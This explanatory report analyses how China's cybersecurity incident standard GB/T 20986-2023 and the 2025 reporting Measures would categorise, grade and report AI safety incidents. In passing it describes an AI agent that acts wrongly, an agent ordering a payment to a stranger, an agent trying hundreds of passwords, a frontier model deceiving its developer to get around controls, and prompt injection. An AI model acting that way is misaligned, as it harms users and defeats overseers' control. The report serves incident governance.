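# Grading AI Safety Incidents with China's Cybersecurity Incident Standards

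## China's cybersecurity standards and the AI incidents they might cover

China's national standard GB/T 20986-2023 (the Standard) classifies cybersecurity incidents by category and grade. It has ten categories, based on an incident's cause, the threat behind it, the method and the type of damage. The grade measures severity on four levels: "general", "relatively major", "major" and "particularly major". For example, a leak of fifty customers' phone numbers and a leak of a national tax database belong in the same category but deserve very different grades.

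In September 2025 TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, extended the scheme to generative AI services, which produce new content on request and include chatbots, image generators and coding tools. It did so in its *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) (the Guide). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces the Guide's ten categories back to the Standard.

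A Chinese regulator who receives a report of an AI failure has to decide which of the Standard's categories the failure fits and how serious it is. This is easy if thieves copy user records from a chatbot company's servers, which is an ordinary data breach. It is much harder if a chatbot's medical advice puts a user in hospital, or if a laboratory finds that a model can write working attack code that nobody has yet used. The Standard centres on networks, systems, services and data, but an AI system can hurt people without damaging any of these.

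### Who writes the rules, and what force they have

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issues China's national standards together with the Standardization Administration of China. Under SAMR's 2022 rules on national standards (*国家标准管理办法*), which took effect in March 2023, the state standards authority sets up technical committees from interested parties and commissions them to draft recommended standards, gather comments, review the text and explain it afterwards. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) is one of these committees. It cannot approve a national standard or order a company to report an incident.

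The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the power to issue orders. It issued China's first comprehensive rules on generative AI for the public, which took effect in August 2023. It later issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (the Measures), which have bound network operators (the owners, managers and service providers of networks) since 1 November 2025.

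CNCERT, the national computer network emergency response team, is the technical arm. It also helps write AI standards and guidance, and was doing so before the Guide came out. It published an AI Safety Governance Framework jointly with TC260 in 2024 and is listed among the drafters of SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654-2025).

What they produce varies a good deal in force:

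| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails it |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The state standards authority | The state encourages its use, above all in public services and government procurement |
| Guidance document (GB/Z) | The state standards authority | Reference only, for technology that is still developing |
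| TC260 practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Advice; it is not a national standard |
| CAC regulation | CAC | Binding on everyone in its scope |

The Standard is a GB/T document, so a company breaks no rule by ignoring it. The Guide, which TC260's secretariat issued on 15 September 2025, has even less standing. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*, practice guides of this type exist mainly to spread knowledge of cybersecurity laws, policies, standards and current issues.

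Speed was probably one reason for choosing such a light instrument. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, a recommended national standard can take eighteen months to develop and needs two thirds of the committee's votes. Even a GB/Z document, which needs only a simple majority, can take a year. TC260 published a draft of the Guide in December 2024 and the final text nine months later.

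The distinction between mandatory and recommended standards matters less than it seems to. *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* (Chen and Liu, 2024) argues that even a mandatory standard is not law. It contains technical requirements, not legal rights and duties, and people have to follow it only because a separate law compels them to. If this is right, a recommended (GB/T) standard can acquire legal force in much the same way, when a binding rule relies on it. *Theories Interpretation, Operational Mechanisms, and Institutional Prospects of Standards Cited in Regulations* (Li and Cui, 2026) distinguishes regulations that cite a standard directly from those that cite it indirectly.

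GB/T 45654-2025 is an example of indirect pressure. CAC's 2023 rules require providers whose AI services could sway public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues say the standard turns the aims of those rules into concrete test criteria. Developers may in principle disregard the standard because it is only recommended, but they still have to satisfy CAC.

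### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and from a system's own failures, and "security" means protection from an adversary. Cybersecurity is *wangluo anquan*, literally "network anquan", and AI safety is *rengong zhineng anquan*, "artificial intelligence anquan".

Translators render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". The official English title of GB/T 45654-2025 uses "security", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the same document as SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). When a Party plenum in July 2024 called for oversight systems for AI *anquan*, the official English version used "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents used "security", as Concordia AI's *AI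 Safety in China* points out. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that December, and its English version used "AI safety and security".

This is why the extension from networks to AI looks natural in Chinese. When a committee on network *anquan* takes up AI *anquan*, only the modifier changes. In English, the same step moves from one profession to another, and some companies deliberately keep the two separate. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's Trust & Safety division, distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system, from AI incidents, which concern the output and logic of a model. A third category covers cyber incidents in which AI amplifies a traditional threat, such as automated phishing.

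The Chinese word also has political content that neither English word suggests, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues at length. Developers who follow GB/T 45654-2025 must guard against 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" head the list. They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it at least once a month. Some sample questions treat talk of Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. A body involved in drafting the standard helped to create these questions, and sellers marketed them as a supplement to it. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* also finds that these standards address output the Party considers objectionable.

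China Media Project offers this as a corrective to Western analysts who see convergence. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, found a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on safeguards against catastrophic risk. The two claims are compatible, because TC260's governance framework covers political concerns as well as ones Western researchers would recognise, such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. This gives regulators a very wide range of incidents to consider. A chatbot's answer about Taiwan and an AI agent that escapes its operator's control are both failures of *anquan*, but the shared term does not show that one set of categories suits both.

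### What a grade decides

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in June 2024, uses the same four words to grade natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies, according to how much they harm society and how far the effects reach. The full text is 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024).

Under the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 (the Plan; full text in Zhengzhou Daily, 2025), an emergency's grade helps determine which government commands the response. A provincial government normally takes command when officials first judge an emergency to be major or particularly major, a city government when it is relatively major, and a county government when it is general. The Plan also makes the grading standards the basis for reporting. After a particularly major emergency, a team from the State Council or a department that the central leadership picks must investigate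 and publish its findings. For cybersecurity incidents, the Measures also set reporting deadlines, and the grade affects whether an operator has to report and how quickly the report must reach higher authorities.

If officials grade an AI failure too low, a county office may have to handle a problem caused by a company's servers across the country. The Plan partly addresses this by requiring local authorities to report immediately any event that could become major or particularly major, whatever its current grade.

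The Plan gives AI a modest place. It includes "artificial intelligence *anquan*" in a long list of areas that authorities must monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious disease, food safety, unusual movements in finance and network data. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI also supports that view. The monitoring list itself is weaker evidence than they suggest, since it also includes traffic conditions and crowd movements. The Plan's separate list of emergency types puts network security, network data security and information security incidents under accidents and has no entry for AI, but it is open-ended and so does not exclude AI.

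In practice, an AI emergency would most easily enter the system as one of those three. The Plan puts the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body that shares its staff with CAC, in charge of coordinating them. If officials classed the same event as a crime, it would go to the Ministry of Public Security. The category can therefore matter as much as the grade in determining which agencies are involved.

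### What there is to sort

AI safety incidents come in at least three kinds, and they put different strains on a scheme made for networks.

A behavioural failure is harm caused by an AI system's actions, without an attacker and against the intent of its developer or user. In a simple example from Kumakaw's slides, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) makes a wrong inference and executes the wrong action. The agent may have had every permission it used.

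Misuse means deliberately causing harm with an AI system, for example by using an image generator to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph. A person is to blame, but the system worked as built and no network was damaged.

A dangerous-capability discovery is a finding that a model could help cause severe harm, made before the model has done so. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked research institute, reported one in November 2025. It tested fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model.

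Some events share features of more than one of these kinds. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them. The agent carries out the harmful act, but somebody has attacked a system, so the event is not a behavioural failure in the sense above. For the same reason, it is the case a cybersecurity scheme should handle best.

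An assessor also needs to establish whether harm has happened. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its bank account with no spending limit. That is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. If the agent orders a large payment to a stranger and the bank's fraud check stops it, that is a near miss, an event that almost caused harm. If the payment goes through, it is an incident in the ordinary sense.

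Definitions of "AI incident" differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) finds that most policy definitions, including those in the EU AI Act and from the OECD, require harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. California's SB 53 falls in between. Its "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or other harm, but they also include a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed.

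Chinese emergency law is relatively broad. The 2024 law defines an emergency as something that happens suddenly and "causes or may cause" serious harm to society, so a serious near miss could qualify. A hazard fits less easily because nothing has suddenly happened. The Plan deals with such dangers through a separate scale of red, orange, yellow and blue warnings, which authorities issue when an emergency is about to occur or has become more likely. A finding that a model can write attack code arguably makes a cyber emergency more likely, but the Plan has no provision linking warnings to an AI model's abilities.

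Sidhu and colleagues also ask where one incident stops and the next begins. A flood happens at a particular time and place, but a flaw in a widely used model may cause a small injury in each of thousands of conversations over several months. A regulator could count those as thousands of incidents or as one. This choice can determine the grade, since each injury alone might rate as general, or fall below the scale altogether, while all of them together might rate as major.

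## The ten categories and four grades of GB/T 20986-2023

The Standard took effect on 1 December 2023 and replaced a 2007 guidance document. Security companies, research institutes, electricity companies, the phone maker OPPO and CNCERT helped draft it. Its aims, according to the introduction to the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 20986-2023* (2023), include easier sharing of incident data, a common way to judge severity, and automatic reporting and response.

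An assessor first checks that an event counts as a cybersecurity incident at all, then picks a category and works out a grade.

### What counts as an incident

The definition is a single sentence in clause 3.4. Beijing's market regulator quotes it in a 2025 draft standard on emergency plans for government departments. The table below lists the parts of the definition in their original order.

| Chinese text | Translation | What it requires |
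|---|---|---|
| 由于人为原因 | Because of human causes, | A cause |
| 网络遭受攻击 | attacks on a network, | A cause |
| 网络存在漏洞隐患 | vulnerabilities and hidden dangers in a network, | A cause |
| 软硬件缺陷或故障 | defects or faults in software or hardware, | A cause |
| 不可抗力等因素 | force majeure or other factors, | A cause |
| 对网络和信息系统或者其中的数据和业务应用造成危害 | harms networks and information systems, or their data and business applications, | Damage to something digital |
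| 对国家、社会、经济造成负面影响的事件 | and negatively affects the state, society, the economy | A wider negative effect |

The list of causes covers accidents, attacks and defects and ends with 等 ("and so on"), so it excludes almost nothing. An AI system's mistake could count as a software defect, and even if it did not, the open-ended list could still cover it.

The damage requirement excludes more, because an incident must damage a network, an information system, or the data or business applications in it. These terms are broad, though. Data means any record of information, electronic or not, and an information system is a set of applications, services, IT assets or other components that handle information. The 2007 version, GB/Z 20986-2007, described a "human-machine system" made up of computers and related equipment. A chatbot that runs on rented servers fits the newer definition better.

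The negative effect is harder to interpret because the Chinese text separates state, society and economy with a punctuation mark that means neither "and" nor "or". The Measures use almost the same definition, and Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025) translates the phrase with "and". Taken literally, "and" would exclude nearly every incident, because few events hurt all three. It makes more sense to require an effect on any one of them.

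Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* concludes that the Measures cover only incidents that hurt the public interest. The Standard's wording supports the same conclusion. A crash that wipes one shop's accounts harms data, but it is hard to see how it would negatively affect society.

The 2007 definition was wider, because an event qualified if it harmed an information system *or* had a negative effect on society. The 2023 definition has no "or" between the damage and the wider effect, so the natural reading is that an incident needs both. A fault that cripples one company's server and affects nobody else was an incident in 2007 but arguably is not one now. On a strict reading, neither is a false rumour that causes panic but leaves every computer working normally.

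### The ten categories

The Beijing draft lists all ten categories with their subcategories:

| Category | Named subcategories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (恶意程序) | Viruses, worms, Trojan horses, botnets, malicious code in web pages, sites that host malicious code, ransomware, cryptocurrency-mining viruses, blended attack programs | 10 |
| Network attack (网络攻击) | Among others: scanning, phishing, exploitation of vulnerabilities, backdoors, attacks on credentials, denial of service, altered web pages, hijacked domains and traffic, supply chain attacks, advanced persistent threats | 21 |
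| Data security (数据安全) | Tampering, counterfeiting, leaks, social engineering, theft, interception, location detection, poisoning, misuse, privacy violations, loss | 12 |
| Information content (信息内容安全) | Reactionary propaganda, promotion of violence and terrorism, pornography, false information, infringement of rights, spam, online fraud | 8 |
| Equipment failure (设备设施故障) | Technical faults, failures of supporting facilities, physical damage, radiation interference | 5 |
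| Improper operation (违规操作) | Abuse of permissions, forged permissions, denial of one's own actions, deliberate violations, operating mistakes, disruption of staff availability, unauthorised use of resources, copyright violations | 9 |
| Security hazard (安全隐患) | Network vulnerabilities, network configurations that break requirements | 3 |
| Abnormal behaviour (异常行为) | Abnormal access, abnormal traffic | 3 |
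| Force majeure (不可抗力) | Natural disasters, accidents, public health events, public security events | 5 |
| Other (其他) | Anything that fits none of the categories above | None |

Each number includes a subcategory for cases that the named ones miss, and the total with these included is 76. In the subcategory names, a supply chain attack is one that reaches its victim through a supplier, for example through a software update that the attacker has altered. An advanced persistent threat is a long, covert campaign, often by a state. Data poisoning means corrupting data that a system relies on, such as the examples an AI model learns from.

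The 2007 version had seven categories. The revision added improper operation, security hazard and abnormal behaviour. It also renamed "information destruction" as data security and "disasters" as force majeure. The disaster category had covered only physical damage to information systems, caused by events such as floods, earthquakes and war. Force majeure also covers public health events, which can keep staff away from a server room without damaging the equipment.

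The network attack category grew the most, from seven subcategories to twenty-one. Fourteen of these are new, including supply chain attacks, advanced persistent threats and the hijacking of wireless networks. The data security category grew from six subcategories to twelve.

The information content category also doubled, from four subcategories to eight. The 2007 subcategories were about politics and public order, covering content that broke the law, online discussion that turned a sensitive social issue into a hot topic, and attempts to organise or incite assemblies and demonstrations. The 2023 subcategories are types of content instead. They no longer name heated discussion or assemblies, although "reactionary propaganda" could cover some of the same material.

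The name "improper operation" is slightly misleading, because the Chinese term means operation in breach of the rules, but the category also includes honest mistakes. The 2007 version put these mistakes under equipment failure, in a subcategory for damage by people that also covered sabotage. Moving them separates human failures from machine failures. This is sensible for an office where staff operate computers, but awkward when an AI agent operates them, because an agent's wrong command looks like both an operating mistake and a technical fault.

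The categories overlap in other places too. A single scam email could be phishing under network attack, social engineering under data security and online fraud under information content. The 2007 version dealt with some overlaps by excluding one subcategory from another. For example, a denial-of-service attack that exploited a software vulnerability did not count as a "vulnerability attack". The Beijing draft lets the city's government departments merge or refine the categories to suit their work.

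The information content category conflicts more seriously with the definition of an incident. A pornographic video or a false rumour can spread widely without damaging any network, system or data. Under the 2007 definition, a negative effect on society was enough for these to count as incidents. An assessor who applied the 2023 definition strictly would have to exclude most of the category.

One way around this is to treat the platform that carries the content as a harmed "business application", but that is a stretch if the platform is working normally. Assessors are more likely to follow the list of categories, since the drafters doubled the size of this category in the same revision and are unlikely to have meant that no incidents would qualify.

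### Security hazard and abnormal behaviour

The Chinese name for a security hazard, *anquan yinhuan*, means a hidden danger to *anquan*. *Yinhuan* is also the ordinary word in Chinese workplace safety for faults, such as a blocked fire exit, that people should find and fix before anyone gets hurt. Likewise, a server that runs software with a known flaw, or a database that still has its factory password, is a security hazard even if no attacker has noticed it.

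A 2019 Beijing standard on handling cybersecurity incidents, which the city's police proposed, already used this idea in a category called "security risk". The category covers bad management, such as a failure to hold emergency drills, as well as weak system design and ageing or exploitable hardware. The standard's reporting form separates weaknesses that attackers could exploit from those, such as muddled account management, that they could not exploit but that might still bring a system down.

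The national category lists only two specific kinds of hazard, vulnerabilities and faulty configurations, and both are weaknesses in the network that contains them. If a developer discovers a dangerous capability in its model, such as writing attack code, the danger is to other people's networks, and the model's own servers may be secure. The discovery would have to go into the leftover subcategory for other hazards, whose name doesn't limit it to such weaknesses.

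The security hazard category also fits poorly with the definition of an incident. The definition lists vulnerabilities and hidden dangers among the causes of an incident and requires harm, but the list of categories counts a vulnerability as an incident in itself.

The Standard's scope best explains the category, because it covers monitoring, early warning and information sharing as well as emergency response. People who monitor networks find many problems before any harm has happened, and they need a label for them even if a bare vulnerability does not meet the definition.

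Another possible answer comes from the Standard's definition of cybersecurity, which includes the *ability* to keep data complete, confidential and available. A server with an open flaw has lost some of that ability, so one could say it has already been harmed. But an incident also requires a wider negative effect, and an unnoticed flaw has usually had none.

The abnormal behaviour category has two named subcategories, abnormal access and abnormal traffic, which network monitoring tools can detect. For example, an employee's account might log in from two countries within an hour, or a server that normally sends a few megabytes a night might send a terabyte. The category does not obviously cover a chatbot that behaves strangely.

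These are symptoms, and other categories cover their possible causes. The sudden terabyte of data might come from theft, a misconfigured backup or a new customer. The category probably works best as a temporary label until investigators know the cause.

An AI agent that tries hundreds of passwords on a company's server would fall under the abnormal behaviour category, because it produces abnormal access, whatever the reason. A chatbot that gives a user dangerous medical advice does not produce abnormal access, because the conversation looks like any other on the network. The category would therefore cover AI failures that leave unusual traces in access records and traffic, but miss many failures that consist of harmful text. The subcategory for other abnormal behaviour might cover the rest, but only if assessors accept that "behaviour" includes what a model writes.

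The Beijing draft suggests that departments prepare a handling manual for each type of incident, such as network vulnerabilities and abnormal access.

### How the grade works

An incident's grade depends on three elements: the importance of the affected object, business loss, and social harm. Before the 2023 revision, these were called "importance of the information system", "system loss", and "social impact".

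These changes widen the first element, since an object need not be a whole information system. The revision also replaced "key system data" with "important data/sensitive personal information" in the description of business loss. A leak of medical records can therefore count heavily toward business loss even if the hospital could run without the records.

The Measures use the same approach. Their grading annex is based on the Standard and gives criteria in the form of examples, according to CBL Translations, which published an English version. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* describes the annex's three factors as severity of impact on affected entities, extent of business losses and degree of social harm.

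The rule below is from the 2007 version, which shows most clearly how the elements combine. The 2023 revision reworded the grades and added a grading procedure, so it may treat some combinations differently.

**Importance** has three levels: particularly important, important and general. In the 2007 version, the level depended on how much the system's work mattered to national security, the economy and social life, and on how much that work relied on the system. The 2023 version also has three levels, and it cites the national guide that operators use to rate their systems under China's classified protection scheme. The scheme requires stronger security for more important systems, so its ratings presumably help determine the level.

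**Loss** has four levels in the 2007 version. It is particularly severe if large parts of the system are paralysed, or key data is badly compromised, and recovery costs more than the organisation can bear. It is severe if the cost is huge but bearable, relatively large if the organisation can easily bear it, and minor if the interruption is brief and the cost small. Loss is therefore relative to the victim, so a million-yuan bill could be particularly severe for a village clinic and minor for a state bank.

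**Social impact** also has four levels, which combine geography and seriousness:

- It is particularly major if it reaches most of one or more provinces and causes, for example, social unrest.
- It is major if it reaches most of one or more cities and causes, for example, public panic.
- It is relatively major if it reaches parts of one or more cities and disturbs social order or affects the public interest.
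- It is general if it reaches part of one city and harms only particular people or organisations.

Geography is a poor measure of online harm. An incident with ten thousand victims in one city district is easy to place on this scale, but it is unclear where it would belong if the victims were scattered across China.

Importance and loss together produce a grade:

| Affected system | Particularly severe loss | Severe loss | Relatively large loss | Minor loss |
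|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly important | Particularly major | Major | Relatively major | General |
| Important | Major | Relatively major | General | General |
| General | Relatively major | General | General | General |

Social impact produces a separate grade, and its four levels correspond directly to the four grades. The incident gets the higher of the two results.

The rule can be written as a short formula. Number the grades from 1 (particularly major) to 4 (general). Let *i* be 0, 1 or 2 for a particularly important, important or general system, let *l* run from 0 for a particularly severe loss to 3 for a minor one, and let *s* be the grade that the social impact gives. The grade is then

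*G* = min(1 + *i* + *l*, *s*).

An incident's grade drops by one for each level that importance falls and for each level that loss falls, down to the lowest grade.

Loss alone therefore cannot raise an incident on a general system above "relatively major", even if the loss bankrupts the owner. Social impact has no such limit, so an incident on a general system can be "particularly major" if it causes unrest across a province. Because AI services often run on systems that are not considered critical infrastructure, social impact is likely to determine the grade in the most serious cases.

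The Standard also has an appendix relating categories to grades, but the appendix is informative, which in Chinese standards means it gives guidance, not requirements.

### Harm done and harm that might follow

The clauses differ on whether harm must already have happened.

| Clause | Harm done or possible harm |
|---|---|
| 2007 definition of an incident | Harm done |
| 2007 network attack category | Either: it includes attacks that pose a potential danger to a system's current operation |
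| 2007 grades, by system loss | Either: the wording covers incidents that "can" or "would" cause the loss |
| 2007 grades, by social impact | Mostly harm done, but relatively major includes effects that "may" touch national security |
| 2023 definition of an incident | Harm done |
| 2023 security hazard category | Possible harm, to judge by its name and subcategories |
| 2023 abnormal behaviour category | Neither: it records a warning sign |
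| 2023 grading elements | Harm done, to judge by their names, "business loss" and "social harm" |

The 2007 version's definition of an incident required harm, but its grading allowed for possible harm. The 2023 version's categories allow for possible harm, but the new names of its grading elements refer to results. An assessor can therefore easily categorize an unexploited vulnerability but will find it harder to grade, because it has caused no business loss or social harm when it is discovered.

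Local practice suggests a low grade for an unexploited flaw. The sample emergency plan in the Beijing draft rates even a break-in as general if the intruder has planted a backdoor and left a serious security hazard. The 2019 Beijing standard puts everything that does not meet its two higher grades into its lowest one, which would presumably include an unexploited flaw.

China's colour-coded emergency warnings have a counterpart in cybersecurity. *GB/T 32924-2016*, the national standard on cybersecurity warnings, covers threats as well as incidents and grades them partly by the damage they "may cause". An authority could therefore issue a warning about a vulnerability without first deciding that an incident has occurred. The lowest level, a blue warning, is for threats that have almost no effect on national security or public order but may still harm individual citizens or organisations. The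 mildest threats need no warning.

### A hospital data leak, from facts to grade

Suppose a hospital in a large Chinese city keeps the names, identity numbers and diagnoses of 60,000 patients in a database. A technician moves it to a new server and forgets to set a password. Three weeks later an outsider finds the database, copies it and offers it for sale. The hospital's appointment and records systems keep working throughout.

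The event meets the definition. A human error caused it, and it harmed data because the records are no longer confidential, even though nobody changed or deleted them. The sale of thousands of people's diagnoses also has a negative effect on society. The case for a social effect would be much weaker if the technician had exposed a single patient's file.

The right category changes as events develop. For the first three weeks, the database is a security hazard, specifically a faulty configuration. If a monitoring tool detects the outsider's large download, the hospital may first record it as abnormal traffic. Once the hospital knows what happened, the incident belongs under data security.

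Data security fits this incident better than improper operation, even though a mistake started it, because most of the response will involve finding copies of the stolen records, telling the patients and watching for fraud. The 2007 version also distinguished a leak, where an error or flaw exposes information, from a theft, where an unauthorised person deliberately takes it. This incident began as a leak and became a theft, but both are in the same category.

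For grading, the database counts as important because many people in the city, though not the country as a whole, depend on the hospital. The loss is relatively large because the hospital has to secure its systems, notify patients and settle claims, all of which it can afford. Under the 2007 rule, a relatively large loss to an important system is a general incident (1 + 1 + 2 = 4).

The social route gives a higher grade. The leak affects parts of one city and the public interest, which makes it relatively major (*s* = 3). The higher grade applies, so the incident as a whole is relatively major.

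An assessor could reasonably disagree. If the harm affects only particular patients and not the public interest, the social harm is also general, which makes the incident general. The number of victims also supports the lower grade, since the Measures' annex sets the threshold for relatively major at one million people, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026*.

If the technician had made the same mistake with a national health insurance database, the category would still be data security, but the affected object would be particularly important and the victims would live in every province. Social harm on that scale could make the incident particularly major even if the insurer could easily afford to repair the damage.

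## Reporting deadlines and numerical thresholds since November 2025

The million-person threshold comes from the Measures, which give operators between one and four hours to report an incident to the authorities if they grade it as relatively major or higher.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The Measures bind anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. The Cybersecurity Law defines a network as any system of computers or other terminals that handles information according to set rules. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* notes that most companies are therefore likely to count as operators, whatever their industry. For example, a chatbot company and a furniture factory with an order system are both operators.

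The network operator has the duty to report, rather than the software maker. If a hospital runs another company's AI model and the model corrupts patient records, the hospital must report the incident. Its contracts must also require security and maintenance suppliers to tell it promptly about incidents they find. AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) interprets this clause as also covering suppliers of "other services", which could include the model's developer.

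The route and the deadline depend on the type of operator:

| Operator | Reports to | Deadline | If the incident is major or particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure, such as a power grid's control system | The regulator that protects its sector, and the police | 1 hour | They tell CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party or state body, or a unit directly under it | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | The office tells CAC within 1 hour |
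| Anyone else | The provincial cyberspace administration | 4 hours | The province tells CAC within 1 hour and informs other provincial departments |

Operators must also tell the police about any suspected crime and follow their own industry's reporting rules. According to CAC's official Q&A on the Measures, reports can go through a hotline (12387), a website, two WeChat channels, email or fax.

Lawyers disagree about when the four-hour reporting period starts. Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) counts from the incident itself. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025) and Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* count from when the operator discovers or learns of it. The second reading is more plausible because operators can't report incidents they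 don't know about, and CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* also has the duty begin when the operator becomes aware. Even under this reading, the starting point is unclear for AI failures that build up slowly, since a company may learn of one bad chatbot answer in March and not see until June that there were thousands.

Whether operators must report general incidents is also slightly unclear. Zhong Lun says that the Measures do not require it. AnJie Broad agrees that this seems to be the intention, because the reporting website offers only the top three grades. But it finds no explicit exemption and suggests that cautious companies report anyway. Other laws may still require a report. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, requires companies to notify the authorities of personal information leaks, with no minimum number of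 victims.

### What goes into a report

A full report covers:

- the organisation and the affected system;
- the time, place, type and grade of the incident, the harm so far and the measures taken, plus the details of any ransom demand;
- how the situation may develop;
- a first analysis of the cause;
- clues to the source, such as possible attackers and vulnerabilities;
- the planned response and any request for help;
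- how the operator has preserved the scene;
- anything else the authorities should know.

If the cause, impact or likely course of the incident is still unclear at the deadline, the operator need only report the first two items at first. It must report the rest promptly, and the official form sets a limit of 72 hours after the first report. Within 30 days of closing the incident, the operator must send a review of its causes, harm, accountability and lessons.

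The operator makes the first judgement of an incident's type and grade, often with little information. The form has a field where the operator justifies that judgement by citing the relevant clause of the grading annex.

JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, reproduces the reporting form, which has nine tick boxes for the type of incident. These match the Standard's ten categories except that information content is missing, so an operator whose service spread false rumours would have to tick "other". The form's list fits the definition of an incident, which requires damage to something digital, better than the Standard's list does.

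### The thresholds

The annex describes each of the top three grades in general terms, then lists conditions, any one of which "generally" puts an incident in that grade. The figures below are minimums from the final 2025 text. "City" means a prefecture-level city, the administrative level below a province.

| Condition | Particularly major | Major | Relatively major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaked | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
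| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Critical infrastructure completely down | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Main functions of critical infrastructure down | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Portal website or key news site unreachable | 24 hours (provincial government or central news) | 6 hours (city-level government, enterprise or public institution, or provincial news) | 2 hours (the same sites as for major) |
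| Share of people whose work and daily life suffer | 50% of a province | 50% of a city | 30% of a city |
| People who lose water, power, transport, medical care, shopping or similar services | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Unlawful content on a hacked site: time on the homepage | 6 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| The same: time on other pages | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| The same: reposts on social platforms | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
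| The same: views or clicks | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Morgan Lewis' translation gives 10 million people for loss of services under "major" as well, but this looks like a mistake, because AnJie Broad and the draft both give 1 million.

Two further conditions have no numerical threshold. One covers leaks of "important data", a legal class of data whose exposure could endanger national security or the public. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) says that any such leak is at least relatively major, but the annex also requires a threat to national security and social stability. The other condition is a catch-all for incidents that threaten or harm national security, social order, the economy or the public interest to a comparable degree.

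The annex has no threshold for deaths or injuries. A hospital AI failure that killed ten patients would reach a reportable grade only through the catch-all, unless it also cut off medical care for 100,000 people or met another condition.

The outage thresholds cover only critical infrastructure, key news sites and certain portal websites. The portals covered are those of government bodies and, for major and relatively major incidents, also those of enterprises and public institutions at city level or above. A chatbot app that is not critical infrastructure could go offline for a week without meeting any outage threshold, as long as the company's website stayed up, though the company might lose 5 million yuan in that time.

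The test for unlawful content applies only if someone has attacked and altered the site. An unlawful slogan that a hacker puts on a company's homepage counts as a relatively major incident once it has 10,000 views. If the company's own chatbot wrote the same slogan unprompted, it would not meet this test even with a million views.

The final text changed two sets of thresholds from the December 2023 draft annex. It is stricter about critical infrastructure, where a complete outage now counts as major after one hour instead of two, and as relatively major after ten minutes instead of thirty. For outages of main functions, the limits for these grades fell from six hours to three and from two hours to thirty minutes, respectively. The population thresholds became more lenient, rising from 30% to 50% for the top two grades and from 10% to 30% for relatively major incidents. The thresholds for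 leaked personal information and economic loss did not change.

Some guides, including JETRO's and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Final Measures On Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* (2025), still list the draft's infrastructure figures, though the latter correctly reports the relaxed procedure. The draft gave ordinary operators one hour to report, 24 hours to fill in missing details and five working days for the final review.

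### A leak of 1.2 million people's records

Suppose a private tutoring company in Chengdu, Sichuan, learns at 9:00 on a Monday that someone has copied the names and phone numbers of 1.2 million customers. The company does not run critical infrastructure, and it expects to lose about 3 million yuan.

The loss is below the 5 million yuan threshold, so it would not make the incident reportable by itself. But meeting one condition is enough, and the number of people is between 1 million and 10 million, which makes the incident relatively major. The company must report it to Sichuan's cyberspace administration by 13:00. Because the copying looks like a crime, the company must also tell the police.

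If the company files at 12:30 without knowing how the intruder got in, the form gives it until 12:30 on Thursday to add the cause. The incident is not major, so the province has no one-hour deadline to alert CAC. With 12 million customers, the incident would be major and the deadline would apply.

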